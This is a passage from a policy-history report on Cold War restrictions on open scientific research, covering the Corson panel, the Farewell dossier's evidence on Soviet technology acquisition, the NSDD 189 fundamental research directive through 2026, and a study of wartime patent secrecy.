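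The panel found firmer evidence in individual cases. It learned of damaging losses through equipment sales, illegal trade and espionage, but none that had resulted directly from open scientific communication. Most reports about scientific visitors concerned people who had strayed from their agreed subject or tried to evade travel limits, though in one or two incidents a visitor had done clearly illegal intelligence work. According to the National Academies, the panel could not connect any of these episodes to an identifiable improvement in a Soviet military system.

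Some of the suspicions were weak. Deutch and colleagues, the six panel members who received the extra briefings, found that some intelligence officers treated long hours in the library as suspicious, even though most American researchers would seem suspect by that standard. They also criticised American scientists who reported on foreign visitors late or not at all, even when a government contract required the reports.

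The panel called the evidence "incomplete and anecdotal". The government had assigned an interagency committee to study the problem only in late 1981, and the committee had not yet organised its cases to show how much each source contributed. Apart from screening communist visitors, the agencies had concentrated on the larger channels and had not specifically studied open communication. Still, officials who wanted tighter controls had good reason to show the panel their strongest cases, and none involved a serious loss from a university, so they probably knew of none. The lack of such a case is weaker evidence about published research, which the panel accepted had slowly given Soviet science substantial help.

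The panel also had reason to doubt that this help would quickly reach the Soviet armed forces. Soviet weapon designers were cautious about new ideas, and secrecy separated them from the researchers who best understood Western papers.

### Security by accomplishment

The panel concluded that the United States would be safer if it kept making discoveries and applying them quickly than if it tried to hide them. It called this strategy "security by accomplishment". It reasoned that Soviet scientists would inevitably learn of new American findings, but that American industry and the armed forces could develop new technology fast enough to stay ahead.

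The panel expected much of that speed to come from openness. Researchers who can read each other's work find errors sooner and avoid repeating experiments, and students trained on the latest problems take their skills into industry. The panel's main historical example was the transistor. American companies and laboratories shared information about it freely in the early 1950s, and the panel credited this with giving the country its lead in electronics and computing. American scientists also relied on foreign work. The National Academies reported that Americans wrote only about 37 percent of the articles in more than 2,000 leading journals, and 21 percent of those in chemistry. The United States therefore had much to lose if other countries responded to its restrictions with their own.

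This strategy works only if the leading country puts new knowledge to use faster than its rival does. Some people argued that the Soviet Union redesigned its weapons more often and so had more chances to add new technology. The panel thought this point deserved study but had not been able to examine it. It also did not measure how much controls would slow American research, partly because no agency was responsible for collecting such data. The panel therefore had about as little evidence of harm from secrecy as it had of harm from openness.

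The panel made an exception for know-how, especially the "recipe" for manufacturing a product. A recipe could help a Soviet factory almost at once, while a published theory might take ten or twenty years to affect a weapon.

### The four criteria

The panel wanted the vast majority of university research, basic or applied, to be free of restrictions. Agencies should consider classifying government-funded work if it would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. Between these lay a small gray area, research sensitive enough for limited restrictions but not for classification. The National Academies recommended no restriction of any kind unless the research involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

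1. The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other friendly countries that could supply it have equally secure controls.

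The panel would not have restricted research on monoclonal antibodies or aerodynamics. Research on monoclonal antibodies, which are identical copies of a single antibody, was moving quickly but offered no significant military advantage. Aerodynamics had obvious military uses but was a mature field that changed slowly.

The panel's example of a possible gray area was work on large-scale integrated circuits, chips that each hold thousands of transistors. A Pentagon-funded university project to develop a better way to etch circuits into silicon, for instance, would have met the first criterion, because chip technology was changing fast and laboratories did basic physics alongside work on manufacturing. It would also have met the second, because etching is a production technique and the chips could be used in missiles or office computers.

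The third criterion is harder to apply because the panel's evidence did not settle how well Soviet factories could use the chip-making equipment they had. The CIA thought that the equipment and processes the Soviet bloc had already obtained could, if combined, meet all Soviet military needs. Another etching method might add little if the factories ran the equipment well, but a visitor who had spent a year in the American laboratory might help them a great deal if they lacked the skill to use it.

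The project could also fail the fourth criterion. Japanese companies made advanced chips too, and although Japan belonged to COCOM, the members enforced its rules unevenly. An American restriction would achieve little if a Soviet engineer could learn the same method in a country with weaker enforcement. The etching project therefore belongs in the gray area only if Soviet factories could soon use the method and could not easily get it elsewhere. A general theory of how electrons move through silicon would normally fail the second criterion and remain unrestricted.

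Officials would have struggled to make these judgements. The panel found that the intelligence agencies had too few people who could compare American and Soviet abilities in a given field, and that an official in doubt would find it safest to refuse permission. The criteria were meant to reverse this habit by keeping research open unless it met all of them.

### Restrictions in the gray area

The panel would allow two main restrictions on gray-area projects, which the agency and the university would agree on in advance. The agency could bar citizens of designated countries from working on the project. They could still enter the laboratory and take any course, because the panel thought the danger came from long participation rather than from briefly seeing the equipment. The government could ask the university to report any attempt by these visitors to join the research, but should not ask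 it to watch them.

The panel also recommended that researchers send certain manuscripts to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to seek changes but no power to order them. This arrangement was much milder than the Defense Department's proposed contract clause, which could have let the department block publication.

The agency would still have had a strong bargaining position in these talks because, as Corson acknowledged, the government could classify the research or cancel the contract. He also worried that no contract could anticipate every discovery, and that contracting officers would add needless restrictions to protect themselves. A research official might approve an ordinary basic science project, for example, but a contracting officer at a distant Air Force centre would write the contract. The only remedies Corson could suggest were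 clear policy from the top and better training. The panel's request that agencies keep a regular count of their restrictions would at least have made this problem easier to see.

The panel opposed using export rules in the gray area of government-funded university research. It also wanted to exempt all unclassified information available inside the United States from individual licensing, because it thought such information would reach other countries anyway. This would have left most privately funded research unrestricted. The panel considered the risk small, since companies guard commercially valuable results and most research with near-term military uses was done under government contracts. It did not propose voluntary review as a general alternative, partly because few agencies had the NSA's technical expertise.

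President Reagan cited the Corson report in his 1985 directive on fundamental research, though the Federation of American Scientists notes a later judgement that the directive reflected the report imperfectly.

### The 700-page list of critical technologies

In 1979 Congress told the Pentagon to list militarily critical technologies so that export controls could concentrate on know-how, as the Bucy task force had urged. By 1982 the list filled about 700 pages. Corson explained that its compilers had broken military systems down into their parts to find what each one depended on. They did this well, but modern weapons contain much ordinary technology. The list covered mass production of microwave tubes and materials for samarium-cobalt magnets, which were common in commercial manufacturing in several parts of the world, as the National Academies pointed out. An early version even included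 the chemical cleaning of parts for gas lasers.

The list was also secret, so companies and professors without clearances could face heavy fines under rules based on a document they were not allowed to read. Corson conceded that officials applied the rules more sensibly than this suggests.

The panel wanted the Pentagon to remove from its list anything that would not significantly improve Soviet defences in the near term. It also wanted to remove the science behind slowly changing technologies, the science behind civilian and military technologies that did not involve production processes, and components that were not sensitive in themselves. Corson summed up the aim as building "high walls around narrow areas". However, a short public list could show Moscow which technologies to pursue. Supporters of keeping COCOM's lists secret made the same argument.

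### Would universities become a larger target?

Intelligence officials agreed that universities had accounted for very little of the loss so far, but they expected this to change. They said that Soviet collectors increasingly wanted the newest technologies and that American universities were doing more research on manufacturing processes. They also predicted that tighter controls on trade and espionage would push Soviet collectors towards campuses.

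The panel was not persuaded. It replied that basic science would help the Soviet military only in the long run and was available from other countries. The other channels also remained largely open, since COCOM had limited membership and Soviet buyers could still buy from non-aligned countries. The panel thought it was too early to forecast what share of future losses would come through scientific communication.

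This answered the prediction about tighter controls well, but it was a weaker answer to the point about manufacturing research. The panel observed that universities were doing more work that involved know-how, partly because they were seeking more money from industry. It also thought that in fast-moving fields, protecting know-how could sometimes matter as much as protecting the weapons. If this trend continued, more university projects would meet the four criteria and the gray area would grow. The panel accepted that the government might then have to reconsider how much of a risk universities posed.

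## Did Soviet documents bear the Corson panel out?

The Corson panel called its evidence on Soviet gains incomplete and anecdotal, but Washington already had better evidence. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated Western technology collected by Soviet spies, gave a large set of KGB papers to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July, and the CIA had the papers by August. The American government did not publish statistics from them until September 1985, three years after the panel reported.

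*The Farewell Dossier*, by Gus Weiss, who worked on the case for the National Security Council, puts the total at 4,000 documents. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) puts it at just over 4,000 pages, which would be much less material. The papers named more than 200 KGB officers who collected technology abroad and included Soviet officials' assessments of what the effort had achieved. Early in 1982 Vetrov killed another KGB officer in a Moscow park, and the investigation uncovered his spying. The Soviet government executed him in 1983.

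Most of the published detail comes from the US Department of Defense's 1985 white paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*. The department did not name its source, but the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, part of a 1987 study of export controls, identified the source as the Farewell papers.

### How Moscow ordered Western technology

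The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) oversaw the development and production of all Soviet weapons. Designers in twelve industries told the commission which Western equipment and documents they wanted. It turned each request it approved into a formal requirement, with a priority, a spending limit and an agency responsible for getting the item. In the late 1970s, for example, three ministries jointly asked for computer memory for cruise missiles. The commission gave the request its highest priority and a limit of 170,000 rubles. Its yearly fund for such purchases was about half a billion rubles, which the Defense Department valued at $1.4 billion.

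The collectors included the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), the East European spy services, the trade ministry, the Academy of Sciences and two state committees that dealt with foreign science and economic relations. The ministries judged how useful the items had been and how much research they had saved. The commission combined these judgements in an annual report to the Soviet leadership and sent copies to the collectors.

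A second programme bought factory equipment in bulk, often through front companies that hid the destination. It obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment in about ten years. The commission apparently did not score these purchases, so its figures understate how much the Soviet Union acquired through trade.

### The 1985 figures

| Measure | Defense Department figure |
|---|---|
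| Requirements issued each year, early 1980s | More than 3,500, about a third of them wholly or partly met |
| Requirements fully met, 1976–80 | More than 3,500 |
| Equipment acquired each year | 6,000 to 10,000 pieces, about half of them used in military research |
| Documents acquired each year | About 100,000, about a fifth of them used |
| Military research projects that benefited each year | Well over 4,000 in the late 1970s, over 5,000 in the early 1980s |
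| Research costs saved, 1976–80 | 1.4 billion rubles |

Soviet and East European intelligence services accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the requirements met, and for about 90 percent of the items that Soviet evaluators rated most significant. The Academy of Sciences and the two state committees, which worked mostly in the open, accounted for about 20 percent of the requirements met but only about 5 percent of the most significant items.

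These shares favour the panel even more than the 70 percent estimate that Admiral Inman gave the Senate in 1982. Like his estimate, they are based on who collected each item. KGB and GRU officers gathered papers at scientific conferences, so the intelligence services' 90 percent includes some open science.

A more worrying figure is the Soviet estimate, reported by the National Academies, that about 70 percent of the items acquired were under Western export controls. The other 30 percent or so were presumably available to anyone who knew what to look for.

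### Companies, open publications and universities

The Defense Department did not calculate what share came from companies, but it ranked the big defence contractors by how often Soviet requirements named them. General Electric came first, followed by Boeing, Lockheed and Rockwell. The most valuable acquisition it described was a set of documents on the F-18 fighter's radar. Soviet officials estimated that these saved five years of development on a radar for their own fighters, and the Defense Department put the labour saved at more than a thousand person-years.

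About 90 percent of the documents that Soviet collectors acquired were unclassified. A French official who studied Vetrov's papers found this "more absurd" than the thefts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union* (1984), a secret estimate declassified in 2021, ranked open publications as the largest and most important American source of space technology for the Soviets, mainly because of reports by NASA and its contractors. Open material contributed more in total, although stolen items were individually more important.

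The space shuttle is the best example. By 1971 Soviet collectors had obtained extensive American data on it, and in 1973 a Soviet aviation institute was translating hundreds of the documents. American analysts believed that Moscow decided soon afterwards to copy the shuttle with some changes. In June 1982 NASA released measurements of how the shuttle's surface heated in flight, and the agency estimated that these could save the Soviet programme the equivalent of $750 million. This was a serious loss through open channels, but it involved detailed engineering data from a government programme, whereas the Corson panel had mainly defended university research.

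Conferences contributed less. The Soviets named at least 35 of them worldwide as possible sources in their requirements, and evaluators rated some of the papers among the most significant material they received. One radar conference helped Soviet engineers design circuits for satellite radars. But the Defense Department estimated that the seven conferences it listed saved a total of roughly 100 person-years, less than a tenth of the savings from the F-18 documents.

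The figures on universities support some of the worry intelligence officials had expressed to the panel. Soviet requirements listed about 20 American universities in the late 1970s and more than 60 by the early 1980s. The collectors wanted work on titanium alloys from Carnegie-Mellon and MIT, for instance, and research relevant to laser weapons from Princeton and Denver. Those who collected openly, including visiting scientists, brought back information on composite materials for missiles and sound data for submarine sonars.

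The growing list of targets shows that Soviet weapon designers thought American universities had something they could use. It does not prove that losses grew, and the US Department of Defense had little evidence that Moscow had assigned particular visitors to collect particular items. The increase in targets also does not confirm the officials' prediction that tighter trade controls would push collectors towards campuses, because it had begun before most of the new controls took effect.

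They mostly sought applied technology and engineering there rather than fundamental research, which fits the panel's view that know-how was the main risk. However, one of the state committees issued separate requests to universities, mostly for fundamental research, and the published scores do not show what it gained from them.

### How reliable were the Soviet scores?

The National Academies warned that the officials who wrote the Soviet reports might have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors. A ministry that had asked for an expensive item also had reason to call it useful. The Defense Department acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings but still thought the totals were conservative, partly because the figures seemed to leave out capital costs.

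Even if accurate, the claimed savings do not show that the programme paid for itself in cheaper research. The commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, or 2.5 billion over five years, and claimed savings of 1.4 billion. It may not have spent the whole fund, however, and better weapons could be worth more than the money saved on research.

The claim that virtually every Soviet military research project benefited from Western material is also weaker than it sounds. In most cases, the evaluators meant that the material had raised a project's technical level. It changed the technical approach or improved the manufacturing process in only about a hundred projects a year.

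American accounts disagree about how often Soviet collectors succeeded. The Defense Department said they met about a third of requirements each year, fully or partly. The academies reported that collectors fully met half over five years, and Weiss put the share at two-thirds to three-quarters. Collectors kept pursuing unmet requirements in later years, which may explain some of the difference.

The Defense Department published the white paper because it wanted companies and allies to tighten their security. It selected the examples, and outsiders could not compare the paper with the Soviet originals. Gates (1985), in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, hinted that the CIA, where he ran analysis, had prepared the paper. The department's bias makes the small share it attributed to open scientific collectors more believable, since it would have had little reason to understate that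 share.

### Could the Soviet Union absorb what it took?

Soviet engineers used some of the material. They copied an Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept most of its part number, and from the mid-1970s they used copies of Texas Instruments chips in missiles and other weapons. The Defense Department credited Western equipment with cutting the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985.

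A 1987 National Academies panel disagreed about the general trend, judging that the Soviet Union was about 5 to 10 years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses and was not catching up. It explained that copying a chip depends less on seeing its design than on having the factories, materials and skilled staff to make it. Even American companies with full access to the process needed great care and considerable time to duplicate a product in their own foreign subsidiaries. Losing a few units of most products therefore had little military importance. The exceptions were machines that could make many other things, such as the precision grinders for ball bearings that the Soviet Union had bought legally.

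Copying may even have kept Soviet computing behind. Soviet engineers based their Ryad computers on IBM's 370 series, but by the time they had obtained a machine, worked out how it functioned and built their own version, IBM had moved on to newer designs. The Defense Department expected the delay to grow, because engineers who copied newer chips would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections. Roald Sagdeev, who advised Mikhail Gorbachev on science, later wrote that the Soviet Union was 15 years behind in computers and microelectronics.

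This does not prove that copying caused the lag, and Soviet computers might have been even worse without Western designs. Soviet managers had little incentive to innovate, and secrecy kept laboratories from learning about one another's work, so they repeated experiments and missed errors. These weaknesses still support the Corson panel's argument that the United States gained from letting its own researchers communicate freely.

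The Soviet armed forces did better than civilian industry because they had first claim on good equipment and staff. Many of their weapons in service were as modern as Western ones, though the West generally led in the most advanced systems. The intelligence agencies estimated in 1984 that a new technology still usually took five to ten years to appear in a Soviet weapon, but some recent cases had taken only two or three. The Defense Department found that Western technology made Soviet weapons more sophisticated but that the basic time needed to field them stayed about the same.

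### Doctored technology and the pipeline story

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the CIA director, that American agencies use Vetrov's papers to identify the products Soviet collectors wanted, alter those products to fail later, and let the collectors obtain them. If Moscow discovered the plan, it would have to doubt everything else it had stolen. According to Weiss, altered chips reached Soviet military equipment, faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft. He says the KGB never noticed, but he was praising his own idea, and he does not estimate the damage.

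The most famous claim, still unproven, is that sabotaged software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. It comes from a 2004 book by Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had served with Weiss. Weiss mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline but no explosion, and by 2013 the National Security Archive had found no government documents about an explosion. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the region, blamed bad construction for an explosion there that April and said he knew of no other that year. He had an obvious motive to deny American sabotage, but April was only three months after Weiss took his plan to Casey, which left little time to alter the software, pass it on and have it installed.

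Western governments also used the papers for ordinary counterintelligence. Weiss reports that they expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, which wrecked the KGB's technology collection in Europe. These officers and their colleagues had obtained most of the significant items, so the expulsions probably protected more military technology than limits on university research could have.

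### Which of the panel's judgements survive?

The panel was right about the main channels through which Western technology reached the Soviet Union. In 1987 senior Western intelligence officials ranked espionage as the most valuable to the Soviet military, followed by illegal diversion of controlled goods and then uncontrolled technology. The Soviet documents also support leaving fundamental research open, though less firmly, because the published figures barely measure what Soviet science gained from that research.

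The panel's statement that it knew of no damaging loss through open scientific communication now needs qualifying, because conference papers did help some Soviet weapons projects, although the known savings were small. The case for limits is stronger for applied engineering at universities, which the panel had already placed partly in its gray area. The rise in Soviet interest suggests that the gray area was larger, or growing faster, than the panel assumed.

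The largest documented loss through open channels consisted of government engineering reports. NASA and the Pentagon could review these before release without any new power over university scientists. The US Department of Defense conceded that even this had a drawback, because American researchers used the same reports.

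## What does the 1985 fundamental research directive protect, and what does it leave out?

Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD 189) on September 21, 1985, the same month the Defense Department published its figures on Soviet collection. The directive requires federal agencies to leave fundamental research unrestricted unless they classify it. It went further than the Corson panel by leaving no gray area between open and classified research. But it made an exception for existing laws, including the export laws that had caused much of the dispute.

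### From the Corson report to the directive

The Corson panel had hoped that officials and universities would write new guidelines together, but by early 1985 they had not, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The introduction to the Shattuck Report on government restrictions on academic research*. Staff at the National Academy of Sciences reported that officials were imposing new secrecy rules before the government had agreed on a policy, and were applying existing rules more broadly than before. Prepublication review had spread to several agencies and to some research unrelated to national security.

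The Defense Department also had something like its own gray area, because it called unclassified information "sensitive" if export rules covered it. The Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data* describes a "sensitive" stamp that kept foreigners out of some research, although the classification rules did not authorise the label. The Corson panel had opposed using export rules in this way.

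Disputes over conferences continued after the San Diego optics meeting of 1982. According to *Making waves*, a 1987 news report from the American Institute of Physics, officials kept dozens of unclassified papers out of meetings that foreigners attended. They relied on export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act. Several scientific societies protested, while a few began to censor themselves.

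Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, welcomed the directive in an editorial, AIP's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*. He wrote that the White House science office had spent two years trying to settle the matter and that the National Security Council had brought the two sides together. He also credited Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, and his colleagues with understanding the scientists' difficulties.

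### What the text promises

The White House's 1985 directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It contrasts this with proprietary research and with industrial development, design and production, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. The definition therefore depends on how researchers normally treat such results, not on how much harm the results could do. It is easy to apply in a physics department but works less well in a field that suddenly acquires military value, because researchers there may still be publishing out of habit.

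The directive covers only federally funded research at "colleges, universities, and laboratories". Branscomb pointed out that the word "laboratories" extends coverage, at least in principle, to open work at companies and national laboratories, but a company would still need federal money for the project.

The directive's central promise is that the results of fundamental research will remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It does not define "possible" or list criteria like the Corson panel's. It is also a presidential instruction to agencies rather than a law, so a later president can withdraw it. Its background section cites the panel's finding that universities contributed little to Soviet gains, but warns that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry work more closely together.

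If national security requires control, the funding agency must use classification. It must decide whether to classify the research before it awards the money, so a university that refuses secret work can turn the project down. The agency must also review its projects periodically, so it could still classify one after students had begun dissertations on it.

Having only two categories protects researchers from vague intermediate restrictions, but it could lead to more secrecy in some cases. An official worried about a project cannot ask for the limited restrictions the Corson panel proposed, and may classify the whole project instead.

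The directive's last sentence forbids any restriction on the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The word "conduct" extends this protection to who may take part in the research, as well as what they may publish.

### Was the exception a loophole?

Branscomb called the exception for statutes a "subtle" way out that needed watching, and named the arms export and general export laws as examples. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, reminded agencies in his covering memorandum that they could still control unclassified information under laws that Congress had passed for that purpose. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called this a loophole and objected that the memorandum did not mention the need for openness or ask agencies to be cautious.

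The critics had a good case, because officials had used these kinds of laws to keep papers out of conferences. Reagan could not repeal statutes by directive, so the directive had to make some exception for them. But the laws gave officials wide discretion, and he could have told them to use it sparingly with fundamental research.

The importance of the exception depended on the export regulations. The Commerce Department was already redrafting its rules on research when Reagan signed the directive. Branscomb hoped the new rules would follow the directive's spirit, and they mostly seem to have done so. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a long-standing exemption that lets researchers share basic and applied research with foreigners in the United States without an export licence.

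The arms export rules caused more trouble. In 2001 COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the government was applying them to fundamental space research. Professors had to use citizenship to decide who could join a project, although federally funded universities may not discriminate by nationality. The directive also requires the government to decide whether research should be classified before making an award. The government had skipped this step, so universities could not avoid the restricted projects in advance.

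### Three research projects

Suppose a university chemist wins a Navy grant to study how catalysts work and plans to publish everything. The Navy decides before the award that the project does not need to be classified. The directive protects this work, so the Navy should not require her to get its approval for papers or to keep foreign students out of her laboratory. But if the Navy lends her a controlled military instrument, she may need an export licence before explaining its design to a foreign student, because the design is not a result of her research.

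The Pentagon offers an engineer at the same university a contract for unclassified research on heat-resistant materials, with a clause that lets the department block publication. If the research is fundamental, the directive forbids the clause. But if the university signs anyway, officials can argue that the project was never fundamental, because researchers do not ordinarily publish results that need approval. The engineer could then lose the export exemption as well.

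The Pentagon later tried to prevent this. In a May 2010 memorandum, Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, told managers not to set up or run unclassified contracts for fundamental research in ways that would bring them under export controls, or restrict publication or foreign researchers (quoted in Aftergood, 2010, *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*).

In the third case, a chip company spends its own money on a better etching process and keeps the method as a trade secret. The directive does not cover this work because it is not federally funded and the company does not intend to publish it. Most research on the most advanced AI systems falls outside the directive for similar reasons. This exclusion does not by itself let the government classify the etching process, but the company may still need an export licence to share it with foreigners, and may receive a secrecy order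 if it applies for a patent.

### The dispute over "sensitive but unclassified" information

While officials were negotiating the research directive, the Reagan administration was also tightening control over information in computers. NSDD 145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984, created a cabinet-level group to protect government data and explore ways of protecting private data, and gave the secretary of defense the leading role. The rationale was that harmless pieces of information can reveal secrets when combined, as the government had argued against *The Progressive*.

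On 29 October 1986 John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor, issued a policy on "sensitive" unclassified information. He defined it as information whose disclosure, loss or misuse could harm national security or "other Federal government interests", which extended to economic, financial, agricultural and technological information. Almost any government record could fit this definition. The Pentagon's older use of "sensitive" was narrower because it depended on the export rules.

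The administration did not announce the policy. AIP reports that the public first heard of it in November, when Diane Fountaine, a Pentagon official, spoke to a convention of database companies. She told them the only question was "where will the controls be applied". Jack Simpson, whose company ran the LEXIS and NEXIS databases, asked how it could police its customers and warned that restrictions could hold back American research.

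Pentagon officials were unclear about how far the policy went. One said that it affected only the department's own databases and communications, but others had said they favoured restrictions on databases they considered sensitive. The Pentagon also thought the policy covered university supercomputing centres set up by the National Science Foundation, while the foundation said it no longer controlled the machines. A paper that scientists were free to publish under NSDD 189 might therefore still have ended up in a database with restricted access.

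A serious argument for some control was that large databases and better search tools were making it easier for foreign agents to piece together secrets from public information, as the Senate intelligence committee reported in October 1986. But American researchers depended on the same databases, and a definition broad enough to cover farm statistics did little to identify which combinations were dangerous.

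The policy lasted less than five months. Frank Carlucci, who had campaigned against the Soviet exchanges in 1982, replaced Poindexter as national security adviser and withdrew the policy in March 1987, after objections from Congress and the database industry. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards, rather than the National Security Agency, responsible for security standards for most unclassified federal computers.

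Agencies nevertheless kept inventing their own labels for unclassified information. In November 2010 an executive order replaced these labels with a single system for "controlled unclassified information". *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats* (2026), a list by the Association of American Universities, quotes a federal regulation that describes the earlier labels as inconsistent and sometimes needlessly restrictive. The new system made the rules clearer, but it also made a category between open and classified information permanent.

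### Does the directive still stand?

The George W. Bush administration kept NSDD 189, provisionally at first. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, had written to the White House about export controls and fundamental research. The national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice (2001), replied on 1 November that the directive would "remain in effect" while the administration reviewed its export policies. Her letter came seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, when officials had strong reasons to favour more secrecy.

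Carter's 2010 memorandum reaffirmed the directive more firmly, calling classification "the only appropriate mechanism" when national security required control. But it made a wider exception than Reagan's directive. In addition to restrictions required by statute, it allowed those required by regulations or executive orders, which the executive branch can issue without a new vote in Congress.

The directive was still in use in 2026. In its current rules for reviewing proposals, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, takes its definition of fundamental research from NSDD 189 but omits the directive's contrast with proprietary research (Department of War (2026)). Mayer Brown described the directive as "still-current" in March 2026.

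Recent pressure has mostly concerned who does the research and who pays for it. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, aimed mainly at foreign interference, led agencies to require researchers to disclose more about their foreign funding and ties. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objects that this approach protects the government's money but not the ideas, and that it drives away talented researchers with foreign connections.

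Some members of Congress think the principle of openness is itself the problem. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, identified about 1,400 papers, published over two years, that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese institutions. More than 700 had partners linked to China's defence research and industry. The committee criticised Pentagon officials who thought fundamental research should stay open unless it was classified or otherwise controlled.

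The number of papers shows that such collaboration was common, but not that China learned anything beyond the published results. The committee's better evidence is a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which states that a 12-year partnership with an American professor helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. Like the Soviet scores, this assessment may be exaggerated, because its authors had reason to praise the partnership.

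The committee's chairman proposed a bill to cut off federal science funding to researchers who work with certain Chinese and other foreign institutions. Congress left it out of the defence act for 2026, according to AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026), but the Pentagon adopted some similar measures in January. It stopped funding fundamental research with Chinese companies on its list of military companies, and ordered annual checks of at least a quarter of the awards that did not already require special security measures.

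These funding bans are hard to reconcile with the directive's rule against restricting the "conduct" of unclassified research. The statutory exception covers part of them, because Congress has prohibited the Department of War from funding fundamental research in collaboration with institutions on one list. The department extends the prohibition to a dozen or so other lists on the authority of its own memoranda. It could argue that it is choosing what to fund rather than restricting research, and under its rules co-authorship alone is not a reason to reject a proposal. But the effect on a professor who needs the grant is much the same.

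In August 2026 the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) called for protecting sensitive science without "unduly slowing the pace of innovation". It also proposed automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). Such vetting can leave researchers free to publish, though it may discourage some collaborations.

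A change to the export exemption would affect researchers more directly. The National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) reports that a speaker at a 2024 workshop listed changing how export controls treat fundamental research among the possible policy changes. Mayer Brown sees signs that the government may narrow the exemption for projects or collaborators it considers risky. The government could do this without withdrawing NSDD 189, because the directive leaves the export laws in force. A professor might then need a licence to discuss unclassified research with a foreign student in her own laboratory, as university presidents feared in 1981.

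## How have the costs of secrecy been measured?

Officials and universities argued for decades about whether controls slowed American research, but hardly anyone measured the effect. The best measurement comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office made thousands of inventions secret and then released nearly all of them at once. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) estimates how this secrecy affected companies and later inventions.

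### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

A law of July 1940 let the Patent Office issue secrecy orders like those of the Cold War. If an application seemed relevant to defence, examiners sent it to reviewers from four agencies. One recommendation for secrecy was enough for an order, and the inventor could not appeal. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications. At their peak, the orders covered more than half the applications in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 the office lifted almost all of them except those on atomic energy.

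Reviewers chose important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with others would mislead. Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, and compared those that became patents with 13,131 patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open. He also used differences in how long inventions were kept secret. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for less than a year. If secrecy itself did harm, the harm should have been greater for the earlier inventions.

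Gross found that among firms without wartime government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by a later patent, relative to open patents from the same field and year. The patents that reviewers had left open showed no such pattern. He found no effect among government contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, and no clear effect when he combined the two groups.

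Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret invention, and the gap then closed. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions. Other inventors eventually built on the secret work, so the main harm was delay.

The effect on the companies lasted longer. Allowing for pre-war records, Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was 25 to 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field after the war than a firm with hardly any secret applications. For small firms the difference was 40 to 67 points. It persisted until at least 1960. These firms may have stopped inventing in the field or kept their inventions as trade secrets. Gross leans towards thinking they stopped inventing, because he would expect mainly large firms to switch to trade secrets.

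Secrecy also seems to have kept some products off the market. Gross searched Du Pont's catalogues for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues, but almost none from secret patents were in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. This evidence comes from one company, and its competitors may have sold products that did the same job.

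Gross tested whether the secrecy orders hid the technology by tracing new words from patent titles through other patents and millions of scanned books. Words from secret patents became more common, relative to words from open ones, only from 1945, when the orders ended. He concludes that the policy kept sensitive technology out of public view. But the test covers only published text, so it cannot show what Germany or the Soviet Union knew through spying. The government was also classifying its own work on many of the same technologies, and the test cannot separate the effects of the two policies.

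Gross could not estimate the cost to the whole country. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, which suggests that the damage was limited, but he had no similar fields without secrecy for comparison. His citation records begin only in 1947. He could not identify about a quarter of the orders, though this probably makes his estimates too low, because some secret patents would be in his comparison group.

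His results do not transfer easily to the Cold War, when most secrecy orders covered work that was already secret. Orders have also become much rarer. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171, about one for every 5,000 applications.

### How long do technical secrets last?

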